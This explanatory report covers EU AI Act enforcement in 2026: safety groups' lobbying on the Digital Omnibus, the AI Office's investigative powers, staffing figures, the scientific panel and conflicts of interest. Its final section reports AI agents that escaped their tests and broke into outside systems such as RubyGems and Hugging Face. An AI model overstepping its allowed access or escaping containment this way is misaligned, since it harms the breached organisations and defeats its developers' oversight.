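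Marcel Mir Teijeiro and Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab, which works on technical standards, did publish detailed requests. According to FLI's summary, they asked negotiators to:

- keep the registration duty
- require the EU by law to give the AI Office enough resources
- support the Office's new oversight powers
- keep product rules close to the Council's version, which left more of them under the Act
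- make providers of general-purpose models share more responsibility with the companies that build on them

These requests combined the concerns of rights groups and safety groups. They also show why it helps to negotiate over details. Parliament had already proposed the clause on resources, for example, so Mir Teijeiro and Holtman only had to argue for keeping it. The amended Act contains a clause on resources but leaves the amount to the EU budget.

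Safety groups had good reasons not to join the call for rejection. The delay affected rules on hiring tools and medical devices, not on the most capable models. Voting down the Omnibus would have denied the AI Office its new powers. A group worried about biological weapons could reasonably have thought the deal was, on balance, good for its cause.

But safety groups also had a reason to worry about the Omnibus. EDRi argued that companies had learned they could attack a rule between its adoption and its first use. The same tactic could work against the rules for general-purpose models, especially if the first fines are large. Pour Demain and The Future Society had sided with rights groups over the Code's list of risks, where their interests overlapped. Their interests overlapped less on the Omnibus, because the threat to safety groups came from the precedent, not from an amendment already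 proposed.

### Who saved the rules for general-purpose models?

At least one lobbyist tried to have the rules paused. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an unsigned submission in the German lobby register, asked negotiators to "stop the clock" on the whole AI Act, including the duties for general-purpose models, until at least August 2028. Those duties had applied since August 2025, so the pause would have excused companies from rules they were already supposed to follow. The submission also asked that the AI Office consider how its enforcement affects competitiveness and innovation.

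The request came after Parliament had adopted a text without such a pause, but it still had a chance. Several provisions in the final law had not been in any institution's earlier position, according to an alert about the deal, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The negotiators did not grant the pause. A guide from the law firm CMS (2026) describes the main obligations for general-purpose models as "generally unchanged". The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity, but the duties and their dates stayed in place.

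A safety group could easily claim this as a success, but the claim would be very hard to check. If a group prevents a change, the law looks the same as if nobody had proposed it, so there is no new clause whose origin people can look for. A group could therefore tell its donors that it had stopped any bad idea the EU didn't adopt last year.

The evidence is better for the registration duty. The Commission proposed in writing to abolish it, so the threat was real. Rights groups objected in February 2026, and in March the Council and Parliament both put a simplified duty back. EDRi makes the fairly modest claim that civil society "pushed hard against this, together with many partners".

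Even there, EDRi can't show that its members changed the outcome. The EU's data protection authorities, BEUC and the main association of European doctors all opposed abolishing the duty, and a ministry official could easily have given more weight to the data protection authorities than to a campaign. The European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body, also had doubts about leaving the classification to providers alone. But it adopted its opinion on 18 March, five days after the Council had agreed its position, so it probably had little influence on the Council's change.

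The evidence on the pause for general-purpose models is much weaker, because the Commission, Parliament and the Council did not propose one. To credit FLI with stopping it, someone would have to show that a decision-maker seriously considered a pause, heard FLI's case against it and dropped the idea for that reason. Evidence that a government considered a pause might be in the written comments on the Omnibus that the Council of the EU collected from 21 member states in early 2026. If a government asked for a pause in those comments and later gave it up, that would show that it changed its position, though not why.

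The duties may also have survived for simpler reasons. The Commission justified the delay for high-risk systems by pointing to missing standards, but providers of general-purpose models already had the Code to follow. Most leading developers had signed it and had presumably spent money on complying. A pause would mainly have helped a few large, mostly American companies, while European firms that build on those companies' models would have lost the right to information about the models.

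The timing was also bad for anyone who wanted looser rules for the most capable models. FLI's newsletter about the May deal was titled "Pressure Builds over Anthropic's Mythos", after one of those models (Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #102* (2026)). Politicians reading about Mythos would have had trouble justifying two years without supervision for its developer.

Safety groups may also have helped less directly, through their work on the Code. If the drafters hadn't finished it, companies could have made the same complaint about general-purpose models that they made about high-risk systems, that they had to comply but nobody had told them how. The drafters and the AI Office deserve most of the credit for finishing the Code, which made a pause harder to justify, but the groups that commented on each draft also contributed.

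## What do they ask of the AI Office now that it can enforce the rules?

The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models almost unchanged, and since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to punish companies that ignore them. Safety groups now mainly want the Office to use its powers early, to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and to hire enough people to do both. By early December the Office had sent companies formal questions, including some about the outside testing that safety groups had lobbied for. There are no published accounts of a fine or of a model being taken off the market.

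### From a question to a fine

Suppose the Office suspects that a company gave its outside testers only two days with a new model. It could proceed like this:

1. It talks to the company informally. The Office calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" and prefers to start with them, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.
2. It sends a formal request for information under Article 91, which must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
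3. If the answers fall short, it evaluates the model itself under Article 92.
4. It tells the company to fix the problem. In serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
5. It fines the company.

According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a company also risks a fine before the last step if it ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a gentler procedure, in which the Commission sends a second request before it fines a company for not replying.

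The Office's power to evaluate models is only useful if it can get access to them. The EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Office could fine a company for refusing access, but it would be odd to do so when the company's own government had forbidden it to give access.

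### "Actively and early"

Just before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society organisations urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen in a letter to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". SaferAI, the Paris safety group, was one of the organisations behind the letter. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and several MEPs, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director also signed.

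In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, said she expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years", so she wanted the request on record before the first decisions. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but not neglecting biological risks or loss of control just because they had not yet caused a visible accident.

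The signatories also argued that the regime's credibility depended on penalties "in appropriate circumstances". The timing was difficult because the Commission had just announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, and President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Most of the companies the AI Office would have to fine are also American.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv had reported on the requests by the 26th.

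Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. It sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

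The question about outside evaluators is the most interesting to safety groups because the Office could learn from the answers how often companies rely on the Code's two exceptions to outside testing and how convincing their reasons are.

Outsiders may never see how companies answered the Commission's questions about safety. The Commission hasn't named the companies it asked, and Virkkunen said that it had left some providers out because it was already in close contact with them. If a company wasn't asked, that could mean the Office was satisfied with it or that they were still arguing in private. On 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

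Touzet had asked the Office to concentrate on a few companies, but in August it wrote to dozens. That may still be a reasonable use of its time, because an official can check in minutes whether a company has published a summary, whereas judging a company's defences against theft could take months.

There is little reason to think the letter caused the requests. The copyright questions followed informal ones that companies had left unanswered, and the Office had been discussing compliance with providers since 2025. The letter may have helped officials defend a quick start, but nobody has published evidence of that.

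In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Risto Uuk of FLI called the requests for training summaries "a necessary first step" and added that requests alone "are not enough to enforce the AI Act". It is useful for a safety group to say this in public, because the Office can hardly criticise its own caution. But the criticism is also a safe one, since it would apply to almost any regulator three weeks into enforcement.

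### Does the Office have enough people?

Staffing is the safety groups' easiest demand to measure, because the June 2025 letter included targets. Its signatories wanted the whole Office to be as large as the team that oversees the Digital Services Act.

In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Other published figures differ.

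| Published in 2026 | Safety unit | Whole Office | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 July | 36 | Not given | Stan |
| 30 July | 38 | 145 | Commission official, quoted by Soares |
| 27 September | About 40 | Not given | *New York Times*, quoted by Uuk |
| 6 October | Not given | Around 125 | The New Indian Express |
| Requested in June 2025 | 100 | 200 | CADE |

The September figure comes from Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The two sources roughly agree on the size of the safety unit but not on the total for the whole Office. The Office is unlikely to have lost 20 people in two months just as its work increased, so the 125 may be an older figure or may leave out some kinds of staff. The Commission official's 145 is the better number because it came with a breakdown by team.

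On those figures, the Office had about three quarters of the total staff the signatories wanted, but less than 40% of the safety specialists. CADE reports the targets but not the unit's size when the letter was sent, so its account doesn't show how much the unit has grown since.

The Office may get 38 more staff. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the EU "is now expanding" the Office by that number, but Soares described the increase as a proposal that still had to get through the 2027 budget. If Parliament and the Council fund all 38 posts, the Office will have 183 people. Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have 76.

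The 38 new staff almost certainly won't all join it. The Commission wants the posts so that the Office can "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks", and the Omnibus added many, such as supervising AI systems inside the largest online platforms. Even with the extra staff, the Office could have less time for dangerous models than it had before.

The new tasks also explain the request for 38 posts better than the letter does. Politicians were also pushing for more staff. In February 2026 Brando Benifei told an international summit in India that the Office needed the means to apply the Code and match very powerful private companies, according to Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026). The chairs of the Code had backed the letter's targets too. A safety group that wants credit for the posts would have to show that the Commission would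 otherwise have asked for fewer.

Headcount is a crude measure, since ten people who can design a test for biological weapons risk may be more useful than 30 who can't. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Touzet argued that because only about 35 people work on enforcement, the Office should spend their time on the most capable models.

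### The scientific panel

The Office can get more expertise from its scientific panel. On 1 June, the European Commission announced that it had appointed 60 independent experts for two years (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They advise the Office and national authorities on systemic risks and on how to classify and test models.

The panel can also act on its own initiative. Article 90 of the Act lets it send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model, after informing the AI Board. It may also do nothing, but if an accident followed, officials would find it awkward to explain why they had ignored a reasoned warning from 60 experts.

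Several panel members come from academic research on severe risks from AI. The University of Cambridge lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo from its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two former members of the centre, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto. Adam Gleave, co-founder of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, is also on the panel, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). According to the European Commission, most of the experts are academics, and the others come from public-sector organisations, independent research or civil society.

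Under the European Commission's (2025) call for applications, members of the scientific panel serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their work. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that they also may not take instructions and must keep what they learn confidential. A think tank researcher who joins can therefore bring her knowledge to the panel but can't share the panel's information with her colleagues, which limits what the think tank gains from her membership.

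On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and whether people can still monitor what models do. Safety groups had worried about these subjects for years, and now an official EU body was discussing them. But after the summer's incidents, the panel would have had to discuss loss of control regardless of who its members were.

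### Who can complain, and who is in the room?

A safety group that thinks a company is breaking the rules for its most capable model has no formal way to complain. In August, the Office opened a complaints tool that any person or organisation can use. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the tool covers AI systems but not the duties for models in Articles 53 to 55. FLI could use it to report a chatbot that pretends to be human, but not a company that skipped its tests for biological weapons risk.

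Two other channels do cover models. People who work with a provider can report it through an anonymous whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer under Article 89, and Mondaq expects this route to become more important. A safety group still has to write a letter to make its own complaint, but it could help others use these channels, for example by explaining to an engineer what counts as a breach or helping a start-up describe the information it should have received.

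In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), published on 19 November, Uuk and Eliška Andrš commented on the procedure for cases about AI systems. They broadly supported the draft's safeguards on access to the Commission's file but asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. A company under investigation normally has a right to see the evidence, so an outside tester may keep quiet if she expects her biggest client to read her name in the file.

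The companies that signed the Code meet the AI Office in their own taskforce, which discussed risk forecasts and harmful manipulation in March 2026. Signatories become members automatically, but a think tank would presumably need an invitation. Providers also had their own workshops when the Code was being drafted. This separate access may matter more now, because the taskforce discusses how to apply wording already in the Code. If the signatories and the Office agree on an undemanding way to forecast risks, a safety group may not find out until it reads the published summaries.

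The Office also needs people to work out what the Code means in practice. On 28 October it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), a study of a single commitment. The commitment requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. The study interprets the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and produces a checklist.

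Safety groups do this kind of work well, and a checklist like this could change more inside a company than another open letter. The Commission's catalogue lists only its own department as the author, so the entry doesn't show whether outsiders did the research. The Office may also appoint independent experts to evaluate models, which creates paid work for non-profits with good testers. Such a contract would give them access but not influence, because the Office sets the task and decides what to do with the results.

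### Advising a regulator while campaigning to change it

Bengio chaired the working group that wrote the Code's technical measures, and a year later signed the letter asking the Commission to enforce the rules firmly. Ó hÉigeartaigh said at the summit in India that companies should be able to coordinate and "potentially even to slow down before critical points". Four months later, the Commission appointed him to its panel.

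Neither of them did anything improper. People who know a lot about dangerous models usually have opinions about them, and a regulator that accepted only advisers without opinions would get people who hadn't thought about the subject. The July letter was also fairly mild, since the signatories asked the Commission to apply a law it already had a duty to apply.

The objection gets stronger when a case concerns a particular company. A panel member might work for a group that has publicly demanded a fine for OpenAI, and then help write the alert that starts an investigation of the company. Even if her analysis were flawless, OpenAI's lawyers would quote that demand in court, and the Office would have to spend months defending the process instead of the finding.

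The rules are stricter for people with ties to companies. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* quotes the Commission's implementing act, under which a panel member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider during her term. People who work for campaigning organisations only have to declare their interests, which the AI Office must then manage. I think the difference is defensible, because providers are the ones who pay the fines. But it is unclear how the rule applies to some evaluators. Some of the best work for organisations that developers pay to test their models, and the quoted words cover an expert's own contracts more clearly than her employer's.

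Money from the regulator creates the opposite problem, because a small group that earns a third of its income from the Office might hesitate to call its enforcement timid, and readers couldn't know what it had decided not to publish. Confidentiality makes this worse. A contractor who learns that a company's tests are poor can't say so, and if her colleagues keep publishing general criticism of the company, people may reasonably wonder whether it draws on what she learned.

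The Office could deal with most of this by publishing its contracts and keeping advisers away from any company their employer has campaigned against by name. General campaigning for more staff or firmer enforcement seems harmless by comparison, because it is public and the Office is free to ignore it.

### When AI agents broke out of their tests

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Loss of control had been on the Code's compulsory list of risks for a year, so the incidents tested both the safety groups and the institutions they had lobbied.

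| 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May | OpenAI models escape a test and interact with RubyGems, a public library of software |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models got into three organisations; Soares reports the letter from SaferAI and others |
| 31 July | Commission officials say that OpenAI and Anthropic briefed them before going public |
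| 2 August | The AI Office's powers begin |
| 24 August | The Office sends its first formal requests |
| 16 September | Von der Leyen says she will bring leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology |
| 18 September | Google discloses that a Gemini model got into three companies |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds its special meeting |
| 14 October | Euronews reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents |

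The safety groups reacted quickly because they already wanted early enforcement against the developers of the most capable models. The break-ins made that request sound more urgent. Touzet spoke about priorities and did not call for the EU to withdraw a particular model. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, went further and called current safeguards "entirely inadequate".

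The Commission was slower, but not by as much as its critics implied. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, described Europe's response in July as "silence". But at the end of that month, officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic and considering a more formal follow-up, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not compel the companies to answer until 2 August.

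The public did not learn until October that the Office had questioned the two companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called it an investigation. The Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so these may be the same requests.

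#### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, later qualified this, saying the Office can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

Four MEPs, including Benifei, disagreed, arguing that the rules don't cover research, testing or development and that this leaves Europeans "unprotected". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, saw no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market, which hasn't happened when an agent escapes from a test.

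The Act's text partly supports both sides. It exempts testing before release, but not "testing in real world conditions". That phrase was meant for planned trials, and a court might not apply it to an escape. But providers must notify the Commission while they are still developing one of the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains on its help desk for the Act. It would be strange to require this if the law didn't cover a model until it went on sale. The dispute also matters less if the escaped model was already available in the EU, since its provider then had continuing duties for it.

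Regnier's condition could exclude some cases. If an agent being tested in California hacks into a hospital in Ohio, it's hard to say how that affects the EU's market, even though the same agent could have hacked into one in Lyon.

Even if the Act applies, its strongest remedy, banning a model from the EU, suits these incidents badly because the developer can still test the model elsewhere. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also pointed out that a company can say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators specify what else they might require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Such requirements would be a good subject for a safety group because they are technical and specific, and an official could check them.

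#### What the politicians did

The incidents gave MEPs a reason to raise AI liability again after the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025. The four MEPs linked the gaps in the law to the withdrawal, and some members proposed adding liability rules to the Act. Axel Voss, who had led Parliament's work on the directive, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. FLI had wanted the directive too, but its newsletter reported these proposals without endorsing them.

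The Commission didn't propose new rules. Its spokespeople insisted that the existing ones were enough, while von der Leyen offered talks with the companies. According to Uuk's summary of a *New York Times* report, she and her commissioners had still not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because doing so alone could be costly. Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed it, and the EU backed it.

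The RubyGems incident may be the most useful case for the AI Office. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required, and so has already taken the position that at least some duties cover accidents during testing. A missing report is also much easier to prove than "inadequate" security, because the Office only has to show that the report never arrived. OpenAI could reply that the accident happened in May, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone. The Office would then have to decide whether that argument is worth testing in court.
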